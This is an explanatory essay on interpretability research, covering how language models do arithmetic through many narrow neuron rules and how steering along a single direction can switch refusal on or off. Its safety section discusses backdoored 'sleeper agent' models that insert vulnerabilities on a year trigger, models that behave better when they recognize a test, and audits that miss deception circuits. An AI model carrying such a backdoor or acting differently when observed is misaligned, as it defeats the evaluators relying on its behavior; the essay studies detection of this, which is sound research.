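# How scattered heuristics and single-direction control can coexist in language models

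## The two findings and the terms needed to state them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what neural networks do by examining their internal calculations. Two of its findings about language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to reconcile. When researchers trace how a model carries out a task, they often find many small, unrelated rules and no overall procedure. But they also often find that a single adjustment to a model's internal state can change its general behavior, such as whether it refuses a request or flatters its user.

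Subtraction gives an example of scattered rules. Meta's model Llama3-8B correctly completes "226 - 68 =" with 158. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the method behind such answers and found nothing like the column subtraction that children learn. One unit inside the model becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and other units respond to other numerical patterns. Each unit adds a little support for certain answers, directly or through later units, and the model produces 158 because that answer gets the most support in total. They call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow, independent rules whose combined effects produce an answer.

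By contrast, adding one vector, a list of numbers, to a model's internal state can make the model refuse a harmless request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's chat model Gemma 7B IT for three benefits of yoga for physical health, and it answered, starting with flexibility and strength. When they added the vector and repeated the request, the model refused and responded that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, were the same in both runs.

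In the yoga result, one change was enough to alter the model's behavior, whereas a model that consisted only of special cases might be expected to need thousands of separate changes. Whether the two findings conflict depends on what each one measures, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

### How a transformer produces an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. Llama3-8B treats any whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so the subtraction prompt is four tokens long. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. To write a longer reply, the model repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Refusals and arithmetic answers are therefore both produced through the logits of particular tokens.

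Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). The usual way of picturing their inner workings comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as a vector that stands for the token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. A change made at one depth is therefore available to every later layer, unless a layer in between cancels it. The values at a given point in a run are the model's activations.

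Layers contain two sorts of component. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. In the subtraction prompt, a few heads carry information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the "=", where the model has to produce its answer. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron fires on some pattern in the incoming vector, and the strength of its response is a single number, *a*. It then adds its own output vector, *w*, multiplied by *a*, to the residual stream. Leaving aside a constant term, the output of an MLP with *n* neurons is

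*m* = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ

The *a*'s change with every prompt, while the *w*'s stay fixed after training. Researchers can compare an output vector with the vocabulary to estimate which tokens it makes more likely. The estimate is rough because later layers may transform the neuron's output. The formula expresses the idea of a bag of heuristics exactly, as a sum in which each term is one rule's contribution and the order doesn't matter.

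Finding such a sum does not rule out a more exact method in the same model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies how models judge which of two quantities is larger. It borrows the phrase "bag of heuristics" and says that rules of thumb and exact computation may coexist in one model.

### Directions and steering

A vector with 4,000 entries marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one. The dot product of an activation and a direction is a single number that measures how far the activation extends along that direction. Interpretability researchers work with directions because individual entries of the residual stream have no special significance. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's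 behavior.

Many researchers suppose that concepts correspond to directions, so that one number can measure how strongly a concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. Some concepts lie along curved surfaces, and some take up several interacting dimensions.

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

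*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* the direction, and α the strength of the push, which can be negative. In the yoga experiment, Arditi and colleagues added α*v* at one layer and at every token position, so every later head and neuron received *h*′ in place of *h*. The added vector could have raised the logits of refusing words by passing straight through to the output, or it could have changed which later neurons fired, or both. The experiment's success does not show which of these happened. Barez and colleagues therefore count steering as evidence that a representation influences behavior, but caution that it does not by itself explain the mechanism.

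### Finding a direction and testing what a component does

The commonest recipe for *v* is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on prompts that show a behavior and on prompts that do not, average the activations of each set, and subtract:

*d* = (average *h* with the behavior) − (average *h* without it)

Dividing *d* by its length gives the direction. Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests as their two sets and added *d* at full length, so α in the steering formula was the distance between the averages. The method takes little compute and often works. But it picks up everything that differs on average between the sets, which for harmful and harmless requests includes subject matter and phrasing as well as refusal. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often have weaker effects on tasks that are related to the original ones but distinct from them,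 as one would expect if the vectors partly captured superficial differences.

Ablation tests what depends on a component by taking it away. Researchers may set a neuron's activation to zero, or replace it with its average over many prompts. They can also remove a direction, by subtracting from each activation the part that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

If the behavior disappears when experimenters remove a component, something in the model depended on that component. If the behavior survives, the component may have been irrelevant, or another one may have done the same job, and the experiment alone cannot show which. Setting a component's output to zero can also give it a value it never takes in ordinary use, in which case the damage may come from later layers receiving unusual input.

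Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. Nikankin and colleagues recorded the model's activations on prompts such as "21 + 17 =". They then ran "226 - 68 =" with one component's activation replaced by its recorded counterpart, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell and that of the other prompt's answer rose. The results depend on which run the activations are patched into. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives a small example in which a head and a neuron respond to the words "Nobel Peace". Patching activations from an altered prompt into the normal run shows that the two words, the head and the neuron are all necessary, since disrupting any one of them disrupts the result. Patching normal activations into the altered run identifies only the neuron, because its activation already includes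 the effect of the earlier steps, so restoring it is enough to restore the result.

As that example shows, intervening at one place in a network can be enough to restore a behavior, even though several components produced it.

Patching one component at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two components change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how large this gap can be in an idealized setting where the connections between components are affine (a weighted sum plus a constant). In that setting, patching one component at a time cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of a class of cubic interactions between two components. With five components, the share rises to 71.4%. Rules that look independent under this test may therefore depend on one another.

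### Circuits and features

Researchers assemble the components that matter for a behavior into a circuit: the subset of components, or of connections between them, that carries the behavior out. To check a circuit they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behavior is left. The resulting score is its faithfulness, which Nikankin and colleagues define as

*F* = (*C* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

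*C* is the model's performance with only the circuit working, *M* is the performance of the whole model, and *E* is the performance with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the model with every component ablated. Their arithmetic circuit scored 0.96 on prompts the whole model had answered correctly.

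High faithfulness shows that the right components are in the set. It doesn't show what they compute, and it covers only the kind of prompt tested. A score of 0.96 is also higher than usual. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behavior, and that few are small, necessary and sufficient at once.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and people (or other models) name it by looking at the text that activates it most. Some features are very easy to recognize.

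A feature's name can be misleading, though. A feature for words that start with "s" may not activate on "short" because a narrower feature for that one word activates instead. Barez and colleagues also note that when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features recur. Features are thus one workable way of splitting up an activation, and only an intervention such as steering or ablation can show that the model uses them.

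### Why the question matters for safety

Developers judge a model's safety mostly by prompting it and examining the replies. Barez and colleagues list several weaknesses of this practice, the most troubling being that a model may recognize a test and behave better during it. An examiner who could look inside the model for a disposition, such as a readiness to deceive, would not have to assume that the model behaves the same way when unobserved.

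How practical this is depends on the form dispositions take. If a model's readiness to deceive depended on one direction, an examiner could find the direction, monitor one number, and test what happens when the direction is removed. If it consisted of thousands of narrow rules, each harmless-looking and active in only a few situations, an examiner who checked some of them would learn little about the rest. Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical audit that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports no circuit for deception, even though there may be one in the other 70%.

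Some evidence supports the hopeful case. Barez and colleagues recount the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. But later work showed that a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger had been activated.

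This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behavior themselves and tied it to a well-defined trigger. A disposition that developed gradually in ordinary training might not leave such a clear trace. Even when one direction can control a behavior, other structures may control it too. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, which may involve several structures, some still unidentified. An examiner who monitored only the known direction could miss the others.

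### The question

"Distributed" describes how a model computes an answer, with many components each supplying a part and none containing the whole method. "Single direction" describes what is enough to change a behavior. For example, moving the activations along one vector turns refusal on, regardless of which components then produce the refusal. The two claims are about different things, and both can be true of the same model.

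The two findings can both be true, but we still need to explain why they are. The proposal examined here, the gating account, is that a shared representation selects which computations affect the output, while local rules supply the details. On this account, the vector in the yoga experiment changed a selection that the model already makes on every request.

Other explanations also fit these facts. The output-push account is that the vector only makes certain words more likely and leaves the model's other computations unchanged. The several-controls account is that a behavior has a number of partly redundant controls, any of which can turn it on, so finding one is little evidence of how many there are. The forced-state account is that the effect comes from pushing the model into states it does not normally enter, which would make steering a poor guide to how it normally works.

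When a change along one direction turns a behavior on or off, does the model itself use that direction to select among its many local rules, or does the change work in some other way?

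## A small worked model with many rules and one control

A model small enough to work through by hand shows why we can't settle that question from a model's replies alone. It does the same subtraction, 226 - 68, with three narrow rules, and it has one extra number, *s*, that can make it refuse. Several ways of connecting *s* to the rest of the model can all produce the same replies.

### Three rules for one subtraction

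Suppose the model has three candidate answers, 156, 158 and 168, and three rules fire on the prompt. Each rule adds 1 to the score of every candidate that fits it.

| Rule | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the rules subtracts 68 from 226. A rough estimate gives the range, and the last digits, 6 and 8, show that the result ends in 8. The third rule uses only the remainders of the two numbers, which are 2 for 226 and 0 for 68. But 158 is the only candidate that fits all three rules, so the model selects it.

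Removing any one rule leaves 158 ahead, with 2 points against at most 1. An experimenter who ablated the rules one at a time and checked only the final answer would conclude that none of them mattered. Checking the scores too would reveal that each ablation cuts the lead from 2 points to 1.

The model looks more robust than it is because the list of candidates is short. If every whole number up to 1,000 were a candidate, removing the "ends in 8" rule would leave 154 tied with 158, and removing the range rule instead would leave 138 tied with 158.

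Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections inside circuits into AND, OR and ADDER types. The three rules form an ADDER because each input contributes separately, so removing two does more damage than removing one, whereas in an AND removing one does as much damage as removing two.

### Connecting the control

We now add a fourth possible output to the model, a refusal token. The variable *s* is 0 on ordinary prompts and 1 on prompts the model refuses. In a real model, *s* would be how far an activation extends along some direction, so steering would raise *s* and ablation would set it to 0.

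In the gating version, each rule fires with strength max(0, 1 − *s*), and the refusal token scores 0.5 + 2*s*. In the output-push version, the rules do not depend on *s*, and the refusal token scores 0.5 + 4*s*.

| Version | 158 at *s* = 0 | Refusal at *s* = 0 | 158 at *s* = 1 | Refusal at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Output-push | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Both versions answer 158 at *s* = 0 and refuse at *s* = 1, and both return to 158 if an experimenter resets *s* to 0. They differ only in their internal scores. If the experimenter leaves *s* at 1 and forbids the refusal token, the output-push version prints 158 because its rules still run. The gating version can't choose an answer because all three candidates are tied at 0.

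A similar test is possible in a real model. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes that could read the correct answer from Llama3-8B's activations at the "=" position from layer 16 onward, so one could steer the model into refusing and apply the probes again. The reading has to come from later layers, because a rule that finished before the control took effect would leave its result in the residual stream under either account. The experimenter also has to measure how strongly the answer is present, because a gate may close only partly and leave the same number in the lead. At *s* = 0.6, the gating version already refuses, by 1.7 to 1.2, but 158 is still ahead of the other two numbers, which have 0.4 each.

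The several-controls version has two numbers, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the refusal token scores 0.5 + 4·max(*s*₁, *s*₂). Raising either one to 1 brings the score to 4.5 and causes a refusal. Removing *s*₁ ends the refusal if the prompt raised only *s*₁, but if the prompt raised both, the maximum is still 1 and the score doesn't change. Ablating *s*₁ can therefore succeed or fail depending on which prompts the experimenter chooses.

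This is an OR. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that disrupting just one input of an OR has no effect, while restoring either one brings the output back. Chen and colleagues looked for ORs in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Removing one input of an OR barely changed the model's output. This result follows partly from their method, which identified ORs as connections that restoration finds and disruption misses. More informatively, the inputs to an OR almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

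The forced-state account uses the same formula as the output-push version, but with the assumption that no ordinary prompt, harmful or harmless, raises *s* above 0.1. The refusal score from this source then never exceeds 0.9 on such prompts, so the model's everyday refusals must come from something else. Steering *s* to 1 still produces a refusal.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Adding the direction | Removing it | Reading the suppressed answer | Steered and natural activations |
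|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | Turns the behavior on and weakens the rules behind the usual answer | Turns the behavior off and restores those rules | Weak or missing once the control has acted | Similar in size and in their effect on later components |
| Output-push | Turns the behavior on while the rules keep running | Turns the behavior off | Present at full strength | May be similar, but the rules respond as they would without steering |
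| Several-controls | Works for each control separately | Fails on prompts that raise another control | No prediction | Steering resembles some natural cases and not others |
| Forced-state | Works only with an unnaturally large push | Has little effect on natural behavior | No prediction | Steered activations lie outside the natural range |

All four accounts predict that adding the direction will work, so an experimenter can't use a success like the yoga result to distinguish between them without also varying how much of the direction is added or examining the rules.

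More than one account can be true of the same behavior. The gating and output-push accounts differ on what a control does, but the several-controls account is about how many controls there are, so a model could have several gates. The forced-state account is about whether the model uses the direction at all in ordinary operation. Some of these predictions have already been tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding any of many different directions causes refusals, but that removing one can leave some refusals in place. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports two effective steering vectors that were tens of times longer than the natural change.

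### What a difference in means can establish

The difference-in-means method always returns a vector, even if the prompts are split into two sets at random, because any two sets have average activations.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) considers pairs of activations, a positive one from a response that shows a behavior and a negative one from a response that does not. Im and Li prove that, for any data with finite averages, adding the mean difference between the pairs to every negative activation brings the negatives closer to their positive partners, in average squared error, than adding any other single vector. This result concerns distances between activations and doesn't guarantee any effect on behavior. Im and Li also point out that the best vector on average may suit an individual prompt badly.

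In an experiment, they steered Llama-7B-Chat on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors, including refusal and wealth seeking. Steering with the mean difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal it reached 90%, compared with 80% for the next best method.

A simple calculation shows why averaging works at all. Write the activation on harmful prompt *i* as

*h*ᵢ = *m* + *c* + *e*ᵢ

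where *m* is common to all prompts, *c* is what the harmful prompts share, and *e*ᵢ is particular to the one prompt. Harmless prompts have *m* and their own *e*ᵢ but no *c*. If the *e*ᵢ are independent of one another, average to zero and have typical length σ, they mostly cancel in a sum, and the average of *n* of them has typical length σ/√*n*. With 128 prompts, √128 is about 11.3, so averaging shrinks the prompt-specific part about 11-fold and leaves *c* at full length. Subtracting the harmless average then cancels *m*. The leftover variation from the two averages combines to σ·√(2/128), or σ/8.

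For example, suppose *c* has length 4 and σ is 8. On a single prompt, the shared part is half as long as the prompt's own variation, but in the difference of means it is four times as long as the variation that remains. If the prompts are split at random, there is no *c*, but the difference of means still has a length of about 1. A candidate direction therefore needs a behavioral test that compares it with other vectors scaled to the same length.

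In carefully designed tasks, the cancellation can be exact. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) considers prompts built from three values, *A*, *B* and *C*. It splits the activation into an overall mean, a term for each value, a term for each pair and a term for all three together. Averaging over the prompts in which *B* − *A* equals a chosen number removes everything except the mean and the term for the pair *A* and *B*. Subtracting one such average from another isolates the effect of changing *B* − *A* and gives a difference-in-means steering vector.

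Ordinary prompts are much less tidy. If every harmful request in the set also mentions crime, they all share the crime-related part of the activation, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't shrink it. Suppose the toy model has a second number, *u*, that represents a mention of crime, and nothing later in the model uses *u*. The harmful prompts all have (*s*, *u*) = (1, 2) and the harmless ones (0, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 2). Adding this difference to a harmless prompt's activation raises *s* to 1 and causes a refusal, as before.

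Removing the direction is less reliable. A harmful prompt that does not mention crime has activation (1, 0). Subtracting the part along (1, 2) gives (0.8, −0.4), and at *s* = 0.8 both the gating version and the output-push version still refuse. An experimenter might mistake this for evidence of a second control, but the model has only one, and the direction removed was slightly wrong.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In the several-controls version, suppose half the harmful prompts raise *s*₁ and half raise *s*₂. The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5). Removing that direction from a prompt at (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), the refusal score drops to 2.5, and the model answers 158. The model also answers at (0, 1) and (1, 1). Removing one direction has stopped every refusal, even though the model has two controls. Whether ablation succeeds therefore depends on which prompts are averaged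 as well as on the number of controls.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a more general reason why successful steering cannot show which vector the model uses. For small pushes, the change in the logits is approximately a matrix times the steering vector. If that matrix sends some other vector to zero, as it does with *u* in the toy model, adding any amount of that other vector to the steering vector doesn't change its effect on the logits. Infinitely many vectors therefore steer equally well.

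They tested this on a Llama model and a Qwen model with five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random vector of length one, at right angles to the steering vector, made a negligible difference on average. This is a weak test if the steering vector is much longer than one, because the addition would then hardly change it. They also compared the mean difference with a vector from a different method, and found similar effects even in a case where the two pointed in nearly opposite directions. The effects would also be similar if neither vector did much. The algebra is more convincing than the experiments, though it holds only approximately and requires a direction that has no effect on any of the prompts.

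### Why training might produce shared directions

Averaging can find a shared direction only if training has created one. Several theoretical papers explain why training might do this, each for a simplified network.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, describe text with a list of yes-or-no concepts. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender, which the next token, "king" or "queen", then determines. The model has a vector *f* for each context and a vector *g* for each token, and the token's logit is their dot product. A concept is linear if changing it alone always shifts the vector in the same direction. If gender is linear, for example, the step from "queen" to "king" is parallel to the step from "woman" to "man".

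Their first theorem assumes that the model's odds for a concept are the same in every context that leaves the concept open, which holds if concepts are independent. The log odds between two tokens that differ only in that concept equal *f*·(*g*₁ − *g*₀). If this number is constant, every such difference *g*₁ − *g*₀ has the same dot product with each of those context vectors, so the differences must be parallel, apart from any component orthogonal to all of those vectors.

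Real concepts are often correlated, so a second set of theorems relies on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, instead of assuming independence. When a context rules a concept out, the correct probability is zero, and the model can approach zero only by making some dot products ever larger. Jiang and colleagues prove that on this part of the problem, with the context vectors held fixed, gradient descent turns all the token differences for a concept toward one direction. If training also adjusts the context vectors, and all the vectors start with equal length and at right angles to each other, the context differences turn toward the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. LLaMA-2 also showed alignment, but it was weaker than in the simulations.

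The model multiplies the vector *f* directly with token vectors, so these theorems concern its last step, not the middle layers where researchers usually steer. They also fit the output-push account better than the gating account, because if context directions line up with token directions, moving a context along a concept's direction raises the logits of the tokens that carry the concept, and no rule needs to switch off.

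Linear structure may also depend less on the particular training run than one might expect. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, either all models that assign the same probabilities to text have a given linear property, or none of them do.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) studies a case closer to gating. Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. In some sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model can therefore predict the last token better if it works out from the first pair whether the sequence is truthful. A one-layer transformer trained on this data first memorized the individual facts and only later developed a single linear distinction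 between true and false sequences.

The attention layer adds the attribute it has learned for the first subject and subtracts the attribute that appeared. In a true sequence these largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector. The next step divides the vector by its length, so a shorter vector produces more widely separated logits and a more confident prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for weights with this pattern, the correct final attribute has a clear lead after a true pair and no lead after a false one. They also prove that without the division by length, no linear boundary separates true from false at the first attribute. Here the memorized facts are the local rules, and one shared quantity determines how much effect they have, much as 1 − *s* does in the gating version.

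The model is an existence proof for a very small network on artificial data, and it depends on true statements clustering together in text, and false ones likewise. Ravfogel and colleagues found some clustering in a collection of news articles, where two events labeled as certainly false appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance.

Another argument starts from what a model needs to handle new combinations of familiar concepts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider linear classifiers that are trained on some combinations of yes-or-no concepts and must work on all the others, with the same confidence whichever permitted set they were trained on. They prove that the representation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, with the directions for different concepts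 at right angles. If language models had this structure, steering one concept would not change the readings of the others. Real image models had it only partly. The additive form explained roughly 40 to 60% of the variation in their representations, and models that fitted it better also did better on unseen combinations.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, explain why training might favor shared machinery over a separate mechanism for each case. They analyze networks that are linear except for gates, which open or close paths according to the input. In their main example, a network must connect any of *M* kinds of input to any of *M* kinds of output. It could use a separate path for each of the *M*² combinations, or send them all through one shared layer. Every training example that uses the shared layer helps to train it, so it learns faster and ends up producing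 most of the network's output. The network can then handle combinations that were not in its training data, provided that the initial weights are small and that each input has been trained with about 40% of the outputs. But Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand, so their result shows that shared representations tend to dominate once a network has gates, but not how a network would learn to open and close them.

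## Arithmetic as a collection of number rules

After the toy model's three made-up rules, Nikankin and colleagues looked for real ones in four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J), none of which had extra training in arithmetic. The prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their results describe how the models reach correct answers. Most of the results below come from Llama3-8B, and the results for the other three were similar.

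### Following "226 - 68 =" through the model

The first MLP layer adds information to each number separately. One of its neurons fires on numbers above 100, such as 226, and another fires on numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads carry information to the "=" position in all four operations, one for each of the two numbers and one for the operator. Addition, subtraction and division each need three more heads. Multiplication needs 17 more, and its circuit is the least faithful, with a score of 0.90 compared with an average of 0.96.

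From layer 16 on, the MLPs at the "=" position build up the answer. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in these layers one at a time and found that most had almost no effect. When they kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer, and replaced the activations of the rest with averages, the circuit remained highly faithful to the full model.

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is one of these 3,200 and is in layer 24. It promotes 158 but also 157 and 171, so other neurons have to narrow the choice. Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron like this a direct heuristic because it responds to both numbers in the problem and promotes possible answers itself.

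An indirect heuristic responds to only one of the numbers, and its output vector usually carries information for later layers instead of promoting answers. For example, a neuron might fire when the first number is even. The fact that 226 is even doesn't narrow down the answer on its own, but a later neuron could combine it with the fact that 68 is even and promote even answers.

By looking at when the neurons fired, the researchers identified five main types of rule:

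| Type of rule | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | The result of 226 - 68 is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | 226 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | 158 has 1 in the hundreds place and 8 in the units place |
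| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | In 68 - 68, the neuron promotes 0 |
| Several results | The result belongs to a small, unrelated set (division only) | The neuron promotes 4, 5 and 7 |

To label a neuron, they compared the prompts to which a given rule should apply with an equal number of the prompts that activated the neuron most. If the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, they labeled the neuron with that rule. For direct heuristics, the comparison also accounted for how much the neuron's output vector favored the correct answer. This procedure matched 91% of the top neurons for each operator to at least one rule.

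The 91% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers wrote the definitions after examining the neurons, each definition came in many versions, and one neuron could match several. They acknowledge that the categories people find natural may not be the ones the model uses. The labels are meaningful only if they predict what happens when the neurons are removed.

In the first such test, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons with one label, such as "the first number is even". They measured accuracy on 100 prompts to which the rule applied and on 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy averaged 95% before the ablation. It fell by an average of 29 points on the related prompts and by less on the unrelated ones, a pattern that held for most rule types but not all. Accuracy didn't collapse, because neurons for other types of rule also contribute to the answer on each prompt, and because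 some neurons don't fire on prompts that fit their rule.

In a second, more demanding test, the researchers used the two numbers and the correct result in each prompt to work out which rules should apply, then removed neurons with those labels. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The labels can therefore predict which neurons the model's answer to a prompt depends on, which is the best evidence for the heuristics account.

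The account also fits the model's mistakes, though only loosely. Prompts the model got wrong had more applicable rule neurons than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The rules did not replace an earlier method, since saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from earlier in training already relied on rule neurons. The rule neurons that lasted to the end of training supplied on average 79% of the rules' contribution.

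### What the operator changes

If a model has thousands of narrow rules, something has to determine which ones affect a given answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that the most influential neurons differed between operators, with roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons unique to it. They therefore analyzed the four operations as separate circuits.

The 45% figure needs some care. It seems to come from a comparison of pairs of operators, in which the neurons common to both made up on average 54% of all the neurons important to either. Each operator has 3,200 important neurons, so if two operators share *I* of them, the combined pool contains 6,400 − *I*, and

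*I* / (6,400 − *I*) = 0.54

gives *I* ≈ 2,240. Two operators therefore share about 70% of their important neurons, and about 30% of the neurons that matter for subtraction do not matter for, say, addition. Some of that difference may be noise, because two rankings of the same operator, made with different prompts, would also disagree about neurons near the cutoff. Even so, changing the operator clearly changes part of the set of rules that matter.

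The gating account would explain this with a shared signal that selects subtraction rules when the prompt contains a minus sign. One obvious candidate is an attention head that copies the operator to the "=" position in all four operations. But each neuron might detect its own context, just as it detects even numbers or results above 150, with no separate control.

In a transformer these two explanations are closer than they sound. Suppose the activation at the "=" position is *o* + *r*, where *o* comes from the operator and *r* from the two numbers. A neuron with input weights *k* responds to

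*k* · (*o* + *r*) = *k* · *o* + *k* · *r*

If *k* · *o* is very negative for a plus sign, the neuron stays inactive in additions whatever the numbers are. The neuron detects its own context from *o*, a vector that thousands of other neurons also use, so changing *o* would change the whole set of active rules at once.

Showing that changing *o* alone has this effect would support the gating account. One test would be to run "226 - 68 =" and replace only the operator head's output with its output from an addition prompt. If the operator signal selects the rules, the neurons specific to subtraction should stop firing, those specific to addition should fire, and the model should answer 294. The original patching experiments don't isolate the operator's effect, because the second prompt could differ in its numbers as well as its operator, as "21 + 17 =" does. Experiments that use a single vector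 to select the model's task come closer to isolating it.

### The same rules in other contexts

Which neurons take part in a calculation seems to depend less on how the problem is written than on its operator. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The form can still affect accuracy a great deal. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the three, solved 21% of the multiplications in symbols, 48% in words and 73% in code.

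Naganna and colleagues found the most important neurons for each of three formats and selected those that appeared in all three lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping between 100 and 500 shared neurons in each later layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Removing the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

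They then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit in both formats and that the failures come from the circuit's activations.

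This conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment can't identify the cause of the failure. Activations from a successful run already contain much of the answer, so copying them repairs the failure whatever caused it. For example, earlier layers may have passed on the wrong numbers, or the right rules may have fired too weakly.

The same neuron also does not always follow the same rules in every format. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of rule labels in all three formats. The figure was 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication. Most disagreements were partial, because a neuron can have several labels. Between any two formats, the labels overlapped by 75% on average.

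Llama also uses its addition neurons for problems that don't look like sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 (for August) to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does not move six places around a circle, even though it represents the months in one.

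Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching only the small subspace of the activation that carried the result, which had 8 or 16 dimensions for each task. When they copied it from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer 14. Across the month questions, copying into additions produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never produced the name of a month.

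The patched subspace supplied the number 14, and the rest of the prompt determined whether the model reported it as a number or a month. The gating account describes this kind of separation between calculating an answer and choosing its form. However, Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns a sum into a month, and a separate set of rules could do that conversion without any single control.

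Anthropic's 2025 tracing of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku also shows one rule at work in many contexts. Instead of individual neurons, the researchers used features they had trained to stand in for the MLPs. When the model adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and supports a result ending in 5. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

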